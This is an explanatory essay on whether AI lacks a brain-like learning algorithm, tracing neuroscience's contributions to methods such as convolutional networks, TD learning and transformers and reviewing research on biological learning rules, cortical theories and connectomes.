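In text, the largest measured saving in data from known methods is a factor of 13 to 16, at a scale close to a child's. If it held for much larger amounts of data, as Kim and colleagues' trends suggest for their own smaller saving, it would reduce a ratio of $10^5$ to about $10^4$. In Atari, known methods removed nearly all of a gap of several hundred. Nobody has shown what causes the remaining factor of $10^4$ in text. Breadth must account for some of it, perhaps most, and the senses, inherited knowledge and computation for more. These causes can multiply, so four of them worth a factor of ten each would be enough to explain it.

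That arithmetic shows only that ordinary causes could explain the gap. The evidence that they do is that stronger weight decay, averaging, imitation of earlier copies and deeper reuse of the same layers have already narrowed it, each by a modest factor and none by a new principle. A single missing algorithm would be more plausible if these efforts had achieved nothing. The best remaining evidence for one is that models trained on a child's share of text learn grammar but lag badly in common sense, in-context learning and, at least in the early BabyLM rounds, understanding simple questions that two-year-olds can handle. If known methods are enough, those abilities should appear as computation rises, without more data. Companies have a strong incentive to try this, because by Kim and colleagues' figures web text grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold.

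## What has neuroscience contributed to AI so far?

One way to judge whether neuroscience will supply a missing algorithm is to look at how often it has supplied one before. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) calls neuroscience "an essential driver of progress" in AI. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) reviews much of the same history and concludes that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

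Much of this disagreement comes from the word "inspired", which can mean anything from copying a circuit to borrowing a name. So it helps to ask, for each of AI's main methods, what its inventors knew about the brain and how they used that knowledge.

### Artificial neurons

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a device that either fires or stays silent, and showed that networks of such devices could compute logical functions. Six years later the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain learns by strengthening connections between cells that are active together. According to Quanta Magazine, both ideas led to the perceptron, the learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt presented in 1958.

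Rosenblatt did not copy Hebb's rule, however. Let $x$ be the activity of an input, $y$ the neuron's output, $t$ the correct output and $\eta$ the size of each adjustment. The change in a connection's weight is then

$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y \ \ \text{(Hebb)} \qquad\qquad \Delta w = \eta\, x\,(t - y) \ \ \text{(Rosenblatt)}$$

Hebb's rule strengthens a connection whenever both ends are active, even if the answer is wrong. Rosenblatt's rule changes it only after a mistake, and modern training also works from errors. Engineers later dropped all-or-none firing too, because backpropagation depends on calculating how a slight change in a weight would alter the output, and a slight change almost never alters the output of a neuron that is simply on or off. Today's artificial neurons give graded outputs instead. Still, people trying to explain the brain proposed the idea of simple connected units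 that store what they learn in the strengths of their connections, and every LLM is built that way.

### Convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple, responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others, which they called complex, responded to the same edge anywhere in a wider area, as if each were pooling signals from several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, an artificial neural network that alternated layers modelled on simple and complex cells. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten postcodes. Networks of this kind, called convolutional networks, dominated computer vision after one won a major image-recognition contest in 2012.

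A convolutional layer passes a small detector over the whole picture. For a detector five pixels wide and five high, the output at position $(i, j)$ is

$$y_{i,j} = f\Big(\sum_{a=1}^{5}\sum_{b=1}^{5} w_{a,b}\; x_{i+a,\,j+b}\Big)$$

where $x$ is the brightness of a pixel, $w$ a weight and $f$ a simple fixed function. The weights are the same at every position. On a picture of 100 by 100 pixels the detector fits in 9,216 places, so separate detectors would need 230,400 weights, while the shared one needs 25.

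Gershman points out that Hubel and Wiesel's data contradict this sharing. Their simple cells responded to patches of the visual field that differed in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. The layered plan therefore came from neuroscience, but not the sharing that made it practical. It still seems right to say that convolutional networks derive from neuroscience, because Fukushima worked from Hubel and Wiesel's findings and LeCun's network kept the layered plan.

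Thirty years passed between the first recordings and LeCun's network. Zador and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks took so long to come into wide use because the two fields had poor contact. A shortage of computing power and labelled pictures seems at least as likely to be the cause.

Convolution has also turned out to be optional. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google cut pictures into squares and fed them to an almost unmodified transformer. Convolutional networks did better when both learned from about a million pictures, but the transformer did better after 300 million. The design borrowed from the cat's visual cortex therefore helped most when data were scarce, which is mildly encouraging for the hope that neuroscience will help AI learn from less data.

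### Temporal-difference learning

An agent that learns from rewards has to work out which of its earlier actions deserve the credit. Sutton and his former supervisor Andrew Barto developed an answer in the 1980s, temporal-difference (TD) learning. The agent keeps a prediction $V(s)$ of the future reward to expect from each situation $s$, and corrects it using the prediction it makes a moment later, in situation $s'$:

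$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $r$ is any reward received in between, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The prediction error $\delta$ is positive when things turn out better than expected. A chess program that learns this way can lower its estimate of a position's value one move later, before the game ends.

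*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) credits research on animal conditioning, especially second-order conditioning, with contributing to temporal-difference (TD) learning. Suppose a dog learns that a light precedes food, and then that a bell precedes the light. It will come to respond to the bell, even though the bell was never paired with food. TD learning explains this easily. If the light's learned value, $V(\text{light})$, is 1 and the discount factor, $\gamma$, is 0.9, then the first time the light follows the bell, there is a prediction error of 0.9 even without food. This error raises the bell's value.

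But conditioning experiments belong to psychology. The experimenters watched what animals did, and developing TD learning required no knowledge of neurons. Hassabis and colleagues say they use "neuroscience" in the widest sense, including psychology. This broad definition is reasonable for their purposes, but it makes their history weaker evidence that the workings of the cortex will reveal an algorithm.

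Gershman doubts that even psychology contributed much to TD learning. Sutton and Barto published models of conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based largely on the same experiments, but only the later one used TD learning. In between, they had clarified the engineering problem. If the data had pointed strongly to the algorithm, Gershman argues, they would have found it in 1981. This is a good argument, but they might not have taken up the problem without an interest in animals. Sutton had called a 1978 paper "a neuronal theory of learning", and the two men began working together on a project to explore Harry Klopf's speculation that individual neurons seek reward. Neuroscience and psychology did inspire them, but only loosely, and most of the inspiration came from psychology.

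### How dopamine joined the story

Neuroscience became relevant to TD learning in the 1990s. Wolfram Schultz was recording from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which release a chemical that affects movement and motivation. When a monkey received a drop of juice without warning, the neurons fired in a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer reacted to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

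Peter Dayan, who had already proved theorems about TD learning, worked with Read Montague and Terrence Sejnowski on a model of these recordings. They recognised the prediction error in them, and in 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague published the explanation that is now in the textbooks. With a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ set to 1 for simplicity, the formula matches the recordings case by case:

| What happens | What the dopamine neurons do | Prediction error |
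|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without warning | Burst | $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$ |
| The learned signal appears | Burst | $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ |
| Juice arrives as predicted | No change | $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ |
| Predicted juice fails to arrive | Dip | $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ |

In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether the dopamine signal causes learning. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts sugar water normally learns nothing about a light added to the tone, because the sugar water is no surprise. When the researchers artificially activated the dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats did learn about the light. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues challenged the theory in 2022, arguing from recordings in mice that dopamine instead supports a kind of learning in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its likely causes.

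Engineers had the algorithm first, and by 1992 Gerald Tesauro had used it to build a strong backgammon program. Neuroscientists later used it to make sense of recordings that had puzzled them. This gave AI researchers some reassurance that their approach was a good one, but no new method.

Distributional reinforcement learning also led from AI to a finding in neuroscience. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind improved on the Atari programs by having them predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. One way to do this uses many predictors that react differently to good and bad surprises. Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance. A predictor that reacts equally to both kinds of surprise settles at 5. One that reacts three times as strongly to good surprises settles where $3(10 - V) = V$, which gives 7.5, and one that reacts three times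 as strongly to bad surprises settles at 2.5. Together such predictors describe the spread of rewards. Nobody had thought to look for this arrangement in the brain until the AI method suggested it, but in 2020 Dabney and neuroscientists at Harvard found signs of it in mice. The same middling reward increased the firing of some dopamine neurons and decreased that of others, as if each neuron's response were based on a different prediction.

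### Explanations that came afterwards

DeepMind's deep Q network, the Atari program that Byrnes used as an example of real learning, stores its past experiences and trains on random samples of them. Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of memory "directly inspired" this technique, called experience replay. In the theory they cite, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, records events quickly and replays them during rest, so that the cortex can learn slowly without overwriting existing knowledge.

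Neuroscience looks more like a later justification for experience replay than its source. Long-Ji Lin introduced the technique in 1992 to get more use out of scarce experience, and complementary learning systems theory appeared in its best-known form in 1995. DeepMind took the technique from Lin for its first paper on the deep Q-network, in 2013, and gave a statistical reason for using it, which was that successive frames of a game are too similar to learn from in order. It didn't call the technique biologically inspired until the 2015 version. Ideas about the hippocampus passing memories to the cortex go back at least to 1971, so they may have influenced Lin indirectly.

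Dropout switches off a random selection of artificial neurons at each training step so that none can rely too much on the others. Accounts of its origin vary. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the randomness of real neurons. Geoffrey Hinton, who invented it with his students, compared it in print to the way sexual reproduction mixes genes. He has also said the idea came from his bank, which kept moving its tellers around, presumably to make it harder for them to conspire in fraud.

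A better recent case for neuroscience is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017 as a remedy for catastrophic forgetting. Experiments on mice had shown that some synapses grow when an animal learns a task and then resist change for months. When experimenters reversed the growth, the mice forgot the task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave artificial networks a similar protection by adding a penalty to the error on a new task $B$:

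$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Here $\theta^*_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task $A$, $F_i$ measures how much the old task depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly for weights that matter more to the old task. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also derived it from probability theory, so the mouse research may not have been essential. Large models still forget, so the method is a respectable contribution to an unsolved problem but not yet one of AI's major advances.

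### Methods that owe the brain little

Backpropagation is an efficient way of applying the chain rule of calculus. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general technique in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. Hassabis and colleagues note that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first saw what it meant for AI. People from those fields therefore contributed to AI, but none of them had found backpropagation in a brain, and Francis Crick complained in 1989 that it was biologically unrealistic. The study of the mind may still have provided some inspiration, since Werbos says he was translating Freud's idea that emotional charge flows backward from an effect to its cause.

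The transformer's central operation is called attention, which makes it sound like a borrowing from the brain. For each word the network computes three lists of numbers: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the current word's query with the keys of that word and all earlier ones, and blends their values accordingly:

$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad a_{t,s} = \frac{e^{\,q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{u \le t} e^{\,q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d}}}$$

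where $d$ is the length of the lists $q$ and $k$. Dzmitry Bahdanau developed an earlier version for machine translation in 2014. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later published, he recalled thinking of his English exercises at school, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts. His co-author Yoshua Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing. The designers of the 2017 transformer then built the whole network around the operation, largely because chips could train it in parallel.

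A transformer's attention compares every word with all the words before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Visual attention in primates has nearly the opposite purpose. According to Hassabis and colleagues, it directs limited resources to one place after another so that the brain need not process the whole scene equally. Zador and colleagues say only that the brain "loosely inspired" transformers. Zador, who has argued for brain-inspired AI for years, told The Transmitter (2024) that transformers are almost a counterexample to its successes.

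Reinforcement learning for reasoning, the newest method on the list, became publicly known in 2024 with OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published a recipe for its own version in January 2025. In it, the model attempts each question several times, and each answer's score is its mark minus the average mark, divided by the standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. The recipe does not predict future reward partway through an answer, so it leaves out the part of reinforcement learning that resembles dopamine signaling. It still relies on the principle that rewarded actions become more frequent, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike drew from experiments with cats in the 1890s.

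| Method | Main source of the idea | Debt to neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron (1943) | Nerve physiology and formal logic | Derived from it |
| Convolutional network (1980–1989) | Recordings from cats, plus shared weights | Derived from it |
| TD learning (1980s) | Animal conditioning and analysis of the engineering problem | Loose inspiration, mostly from psychology |
| Experience replay (1992) | The need to reuse scarce experience | Justification afterwards |
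| Backpropagation (1970–1986) | Calculus | Independent |
| Transformer (2017) | Machine translation and parallel chips | Independent, apart from a name |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning (2024) | Older reinforcement learning, LLMs and checkable tasks | Independent |

Two of the seven derive from neuroscience, and both rest on findings from before 1970. Each worked well only after engineers dropped a biological detail.

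### What the experts make of the record

Hassabis founded DeepMind after a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. In addition to citing the field's past contributions, he and his colleagues argue that few of the vast number of possible designs for an intelligent machine would work, so researchers should study the brain, the one example known to work. They expect this to provide new ideas and help validate existing ones. If an algorithm performs poorly in a machine but turns out to be central to the brain, they think it probably deserves more engineering effort.

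Gershman accepts something close to the second benefit, which he calls convergence, though he considers it neither necessary nor sufficient for a good algorithm. He objects to the first. He argues that computational principles are not obvious from the data, and that a researcher has to know what kind of computation to look for. Neuroscientists have usually taken their candidate computations from other fields, such as information theory, statistical mechanics and engineering. The dopamine example fits this account very well, but Hubel and Wiesel's work fits it less well, because they found the layered arrangement by recording from cells.

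Critics of brain-inspired AI often quote *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay in which Sutton reviews seventy years of AI and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods that could use far more computation later overtook those programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. Sutton concludes that researchers should invest in search and learning, and that building in "how we think we think" fails in the long run.

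Sutton's essay, like his 2026 lecture, criticises building human knowledge into machines. A general learning rule taken from the cortex is not knowledge of that kind, so the essay counts against Zador's hope of copying what evolution has built into animals, but hardly against Byrnes's belief in a simple general learning algorithm. Brooks (2019), a veteran roboticist, replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He objected that human ingenuity had not gone away, since people designed convolution into vision networks to make them recognise an object wherever it appears. Sutton had already mentioned convolution as one of the few things that modern vision networks keep. Transformers later did without it, which suggests that Sutton had the stronger argument, at least where data are plentiful.

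Neuroscientists have recently become more modest about their influence on AI. Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra used citations to measure the exchange between the fields, and in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026) he describes a connection that is growing but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly get tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. He thinks the actual machinery of recent AI owes neuroscience "surprisingly little." The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026) presents the fields as diverging. It is an interview with David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. Its introduction suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still have secrets to offer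 AI in the long term. Even Zador and his 26 co-authors, including Sussillo, LeCun and Hawkins, concede in their paper that exchange between the fields has become far less common and that AI often draws on findings that are decades old.

DeepMind probably ran the best test of whether neuroscience can contribute to AI. Kim Stachenfeld, a neuroscientist there, told The Transmitter (2024) that her colleagues chose problems that mattered to both fields, such as continual learning, robotics and learning rules. She said the neuroscience team had since shifted its focus quite a bit.

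### What the record can predict

Based on these seven methods alone, a forecaster might give neuroscience about a one-in-four chance of supplying the next major advance, or much less if the decades since 1980 are a better guide. But seven is a small sample, and the estimate depends on which methods are included.

The choice of methods favours the sceptics in one respect. The methods are on the list because they led to today's AI, but whether today's AI will lead to human-level AI is in dispute. If Byrnes is right, most of them will not. Methods that suit existing chips have also received most of the money, while designs closer to the brain's sparse signalling have had few fair trials at scale. A commentary on Duarte's analysis, listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page, suggests that citations may miss influence that people carried from one field to the other. Lists of inventions miss it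 too. For example, Hinton, who studied experimental psychology, kept working on neural networks for decades when most AI researchers had little use for them, largely because he was sure the brain worked in a similar way.

Other biases make neuroscience's contribution look larger than it is. People remember convolutional networks and forget the many brain-inspired designs that failed, so nobody knows how many attempts it took to produce the two successes. Numenta, for example, has worked from Hawkins's theory of the cortex since 2005 without producing a rival to deep learning. Researchers also have reasons to claim after the fact that a method came from biology, because this makes the method sound less arbitrary and interests a wider audience. Hassabis and colleagues were writing in a neuroscience journal and arguing for more of the kind of work they did themselves.

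TD learning is the most informative case for the dispute about a missing algorithm. If the usual account of dopamine is right, the brain had a powerful learning algorithm that AI needed. But engineers found it first, and neuroscientists recognised it only when they could compare their recordings with the engineers' equation.

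## How could neuroscience reveal a missing algorithm?

To go first this time, neuroscientists would have to find something in the brain that engineers have not already invented. Dmitri Chklovskii of the Flatiron Institute thinks it is there. "There is some algorithm that neurons carry out," he says in the Simons Foundation's *Deciphering the Brain's Algorithms*. He calls it a big puzzle because nobody knows what it is. Some researchers look for it in the rule by which synapses change, some in the circuitry of the cortex, and some in the signals that train the cortex. Others are collecting wiring maps and very large recordings of neural activity, which they hope will show what the algorithm is.

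### The learning rule

Backpropagation is hard to carry out in neurons because it needs information that a synapse does not have. Suppose a network mistakes a handwritten 7 for a 1. To work out how far each neuron in a middle layer contributed, backpropagation takes the errors in the layer above and sends them back through the same weights that carried the signal up:

$$\delta_l = \big(W_{l+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{l+1}\big)\odot \varphi'(a_l)$$

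Here $\delta_l$ lists the errors in layer $l$, $W_{l+1}^{\top}$ is the table of weights to the next layer used in reverse, $\varphi'(a_l)$ measures how strongly each neuron's output responds to small changes in its input, and $\odot$ means multiplying two lists number by number. But synapses carry signals in only one direction. The brain would need a second set of connections to carry the errors back, with strengths that matched those of the first set and kept matching as those changed. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, reviews this "weight transport problem" and other objections, such as the strict separation between training a network and using it.

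In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues published a simple way round the problem, called feedback alignment. They replaced $W_{l+1}^{\top}$ with a fixed table of random numbers, $B$. The feedback is meaningless at first, but the early changes to the lower weights follow the pattern of $B$, so the lower layer's activity starts to follow it too. The upper weights change in proportion to that activity and gradually come to resemble $B^{\top}$. The feedback becomes useful because the forward connections have adapted to it.

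Feedback alignment works well on handwritten digits but much less well on harder tasks. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tried it on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Their network labelled about 7% of new photographs correctly, compared with 29% when trained with backpropagation. Etter also describes sign symmetry, in which a return connection shares only the sign of the forward one (whether it excites or inhibits). Sign symmetry has come close to backpropagation on ImageNet in some cases, so the brain may not need exact copies of its weights.

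Predictive coding is one of the most prominent alternatives. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network tries to reduce the total of its prediction errors:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\lVert z_i - f_i(z_{i-1})\big\rVert^2$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of layer $i$ and $f_i(z_{i-1})$ is the prediction of it from the layer before. During training, the first layer holds the picture and the last holds the correct label. The layers in between adjust their activities in many small steps until $E$ stops falling. Only then does each weight change, in proportion to the error at one end of the connection and the activity at the other. Everything a synapse needs is close by.

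The drawback is that errors spread slowly. *Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) explains that the first correction to reach a layer is multiplied by the size of the adjustment step for every layer it crosses. With a step of 0.1, a layer ten places from the label first receives a correction one ten-billionth of the original size. Mohammadi and Ororbia added direct connections that carry the error from the last layer to the hidden ones, and could then train networks of up to 128 layers with little loss of accuracy at greater depth. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (Innocenti, 2025) had already trained networks of more than 100 layers, but Mohammadi and Ororbia object that shortcuts in that design carried the picture past the middle layers, which hardly learned.

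All these very deep networks did simple tasks. Mohammadi and Ororbia used small greyscale images of digits and clothing. On small colour photographs, *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports accuracy comparable to backpropagation's in networks of more than seven layers. Innocenti says the main challenge is handling datasets as large as ImageNet, "let alone" LLMs. Engineers were training good ImageNet networks with backpropagation in 2012, so by this measure predictive coding is well over a decade behind. Innocenti suspects that local learning rules may become practical only on other kinds of hardware, such as analogue chips. The brain is also a different kind of hardware, so poor results on today's chips are weak evidence about how well it learns.

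Even complete success might add little to AI. Once the activities in a predictive-coding network settle, its errors obey the same layer-to-layer equation as backpropagation's. According to Etter, Burstprop, a learning rule based on neurons' rapid bursts of firing, also approximates backpropagation. These theories explain how the brain could do roughly what engineers already do, but a missing algorithm would have to do something better, such as learn from far less data. Some researchers have argued that predictive coding learns faster and handles continual learning better, but Innocenti says experiments have not consistently confirmed its advantages.

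A form of learning in the hippocampus looks more promising because it is so unlike backpropagation. A single strong electrical event in a neuron can change synapses that were active seconds earlier or later. Etter reviews experiments in which hippocampal neurons acquired a stable preference for one place after a single trial, whereas an ordinary network would need many small adjustments. But the hippocampus specialises in remembering events, and a computer can already do that after one exposure by saving the event to a file. Researchers don't yet know whether anything as fast also builds new concepts in the cortex.

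### The circuit of the cortex

Jeff Hawkins looks for the algorithm in the cortical column instead of the synapse. His Thousand Brains theory holds that each column learns its own model of an object. To do that, it must keep track of where on the object it is sensing. He thinks columns do this in a similar way to grid cells, which are neurons in an older part of the cortex that fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves around.

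Suppose three fingertips touch an unseen object. One feels a smooth curve, which fits a mug, a bowl or a ball. Another feels a rim, which fits a mug, a bowl or a vase, and the third feels a handle, which fits a mug or a jug. Only the mug fits all three, so the columns can identify it at once by combining their evidence. A single finger could also identify the mug by moving. Its column would predict what each candidate should feel like at the next place, and rule out those whose predictions were wrong.

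Numenta, Hawkins's company, used an earlier version of his theory to detect unusual patterns in streams of data. In 2024 it launched the Thousand Brains Project, which is now a separate non-profit. The project's software is called Monty, after Vernon Mountcastle. In 2025, Niels Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects. By moving a small sensor over an object, Monty could identify the object and its orientation. It also learned objects one after another without the severe forgetting that the researchers saw in a vision transformer.

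That is a strength, though it follows partly from Monty's design, which stores each object as a separate model, so a new object has nothing to overwrite. Nobody has shown that the method extends to language, mathematics or programming. Hawkins expects the cortex to handle abstract ideas the way it handles cups, by placing them on a kind of map. The theory's importance for human-level AI depends on whether he is right about this, and Monty so far provides no evidence that he is.

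*Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026), one of many rivals to Hawkins's theory, proposes that the cortex and the cerebellum both work by matching part of a pattern of active neurons against stored patterns. The core program takes about 50 lines, and Overmann treats this brevity as a strong sign that it is biologically plausible, but plenty of algorithms that no brain uses are just as short. Such a proposal would need to beat known methods at a difficult task, and its supporters would then have to show that the part borrowed from the brain was responsible. Researchers dispute whether this is true of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a brain-inspired puzzle solver from 2025.

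### Built-in rewards and training signals

In 2016 Adam Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording suggested that the brain's secret might lie as much in its training signals as in its learning rule. They allowed that the brain might use something like backpropagation. They added that different regions learn to reduce different errors, that these errors change as an animal grows up, and that evolution has suited the brain's structure to the problems it has to solve. One can write the middle part of this as

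$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{brain}}(t) = \sum_i c_i(t)\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the error that region $i$ learns to reduce and $c_i(t)$ is how much it counts at age $t$. In LLM pretraining there is essentially one term, the error in predicting the next word.

Learning to recognise hands is a good example, because hands take so many shapes. In 2012 Shimon Ullman and colleagues wrote a program with a simple innate rule, too crude to describe a hand. It picked out events in which something moved up to an object and set it in motion. In ordinary video the mover is usually a hand, so these events gave the program examples from which it learned to recognise hands, even when they were still. It then used hands to learn another difficult skill, telling where people are looking, since people tend to look at what they are about to grasp.

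Marblestone and Byrnes have since developed the idea around the division between the cortex, which learns, and the brainstem and hypothalamus, which are innate. Suppose the brainstem makes a child flinch at small things that scuttle. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from what the cortex has learned. Before long, the words "there's a spider on your back" will trigger the flinch, though evolution could not have prepared the brainstem for English. In this way, simple innate reactions could become linked to concepts that the child learns later.

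Marblestone thinks such signals may help explain how people learn so much from so little data. Byrnes thinks the cortex needs some guidance, for instance to attend to speech, but he doubts that AI needs all the human social instincts to be intelligent. He wants to understand those instincts mainly to make AI safe. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), which Marblestone co-wrote, also describes humans as an attractive model for safety.

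If training signals account for much of the brain's advantage, AI lacks many specific signals more than it lacks an algorithm. Engineers can add a training signal without changing anything else, and an added signal accounted for part of EfficientZero's success on Atari games. The theory is a plausible explanation for the data gap because innate signals might supply some of the missing information. But nobody has measured how much data a child's innate signals save.

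### Wiring maps and large recordings

A complete wiring map, or connectome, lists a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. AI traces every fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares what researchers have mapped with what they can record from living animals. The table adds neuron counts from other sources.

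| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped by 2025 | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 302 | All, in about ten animals | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All, in a female brain and a male nervous system | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
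| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | Small samples in patients |

The cost of mapping neurons' connections has fallen from about $16,500 a neuron for the first worm to roughly $100 for recent zebrafish. A mouse has 70 million neurons, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, so mapping its brain at $100 a neuron would cost $7 billion. A human brain would cost nearly $9 trillion. Mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated, so without better methods the costs would be higher.

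The fly map has already proved useful. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation of the whole brain. When they switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. In the same year Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network with the wiring of the fly's visual system. They could not read the strength of the connections from the map, so they trained the network to detect motion in videos. Many of its 64 types of cell then responded much as the real ones do. Together, the wiring map and a correct guess about the task revealed a good deal about what each cell does. But the researchers trained the network with backpropagation, so the result doesn't show how a fly learns.

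Jain and Lichtman, who make maps of the brain's wiring, say in *From Pixels to Minds* (2026) that standard maps omit much of what determines a neuron's behaviour, including its receptors, its ion channels and the chemicals that can change the state of a whole circuit. A map also records only one moment in a dead brain, so it can't show learning as it happens. Similarly, someone who had every weight of a released LLM and a recording of all its activity while people used it would not find backpropagation in the recording, because it ran only during training. To find the brain's learning algorithm, neuroscientists need to watch synapses change as an animal learns and identify the signals that change them.

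Maps can still help eliminate theories. Exact backpropagation would need return connections that match the forward ones, and some versions of predictive coding need separate neurons to carry errors. A good enough map could show whether these exist. It would help even more alongside recordings of neural activity from the same animal. For the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then mapped the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired data exceptionally rare.

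### The microprocessor and the worm

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Kording tested whether complete data would be enough by trying neuroscientists' methods on the 6502 microprocessor, a chip that engineers already understood and that ran early home computers and games consoles. In a simulation, they had the wiring of all 3,510 transistors and a perfect record of their activity, and they could disable any transistor. They treated three games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as the chip's behaviour.

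Disabling some transistors stopped one game and left the others running. A neuroscientist might have concluded that these transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*, but they only performed some basic operation that one game happened to need. The activity of other transistors rose and fell with the brightness of the screen, though they had no particular role in controlling it. The methods found plenty of patterns but did not reveal how the chip fetches instructions, stores numbers and does arithmetic.

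This is strong evidence that data alone do not produce a theory. It is weaker evidence that neuroscience will fail, because Jonas and Kording deliberately put aside what they knew about computers. Someone looking for a clock, a store of numbers and an adding circuit would have done much better. The chip also doesn't learn, so they could not test whether the methods would find a learning rule.

The difficulty of simulating the worm *C. elegans* is harder to explain away. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, and *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* lists several attempts since about 1997 to build a working simulation. A 2024 model from Beijing covers 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. It can zigzag forward but cannot learn, whereas a real worm remembers which food made it sick. Jain and Lichtman attribute the difficulty to the complexity that evolution has built up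 over millions of years, one accident on top of another.

Missing measurements explain part of the failure. The original map did not give the strengths of the connections or reliably show which ones excite and which inhibit. Worm neurons also influence one another through chemicals that drift between cells, which a wiring map does not show. The effort has also been small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Still, if researchers have not built a faithful model after forty years with a map of 302 neurons, a map of the human cortex is unlikely to lead to one quickly.

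### Copying the algorithm without the biology

Byrnes answered this objection in a 2020 essay, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. His example is a group of about thirty neurons in crabs and lobsters that generates a rhythm. Neuroscientists have established the wiring, but after decades of work they still cannot fully explain how the neurons generate the rhythm. Yet it is only a steady oscillation, which Byrnes says he could program in one line. He argues that whenever a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, and then write code that does the same.

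He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to discover than those of a tiny worm. Any detail of the worm might be a side effect, or an adaptation to something that happens once every five generations. Human intelligence is a known set of abilities, so researchers can tell when they have reproduced it.

The history of AI supports his view of biological detail, since convolutional networks succeeded without most of it. The failed worm projects are also weaker evidence against him than they first seem, because they were trying to reproduce a particular animal's nervous system, which an engineer doesn't need to do.

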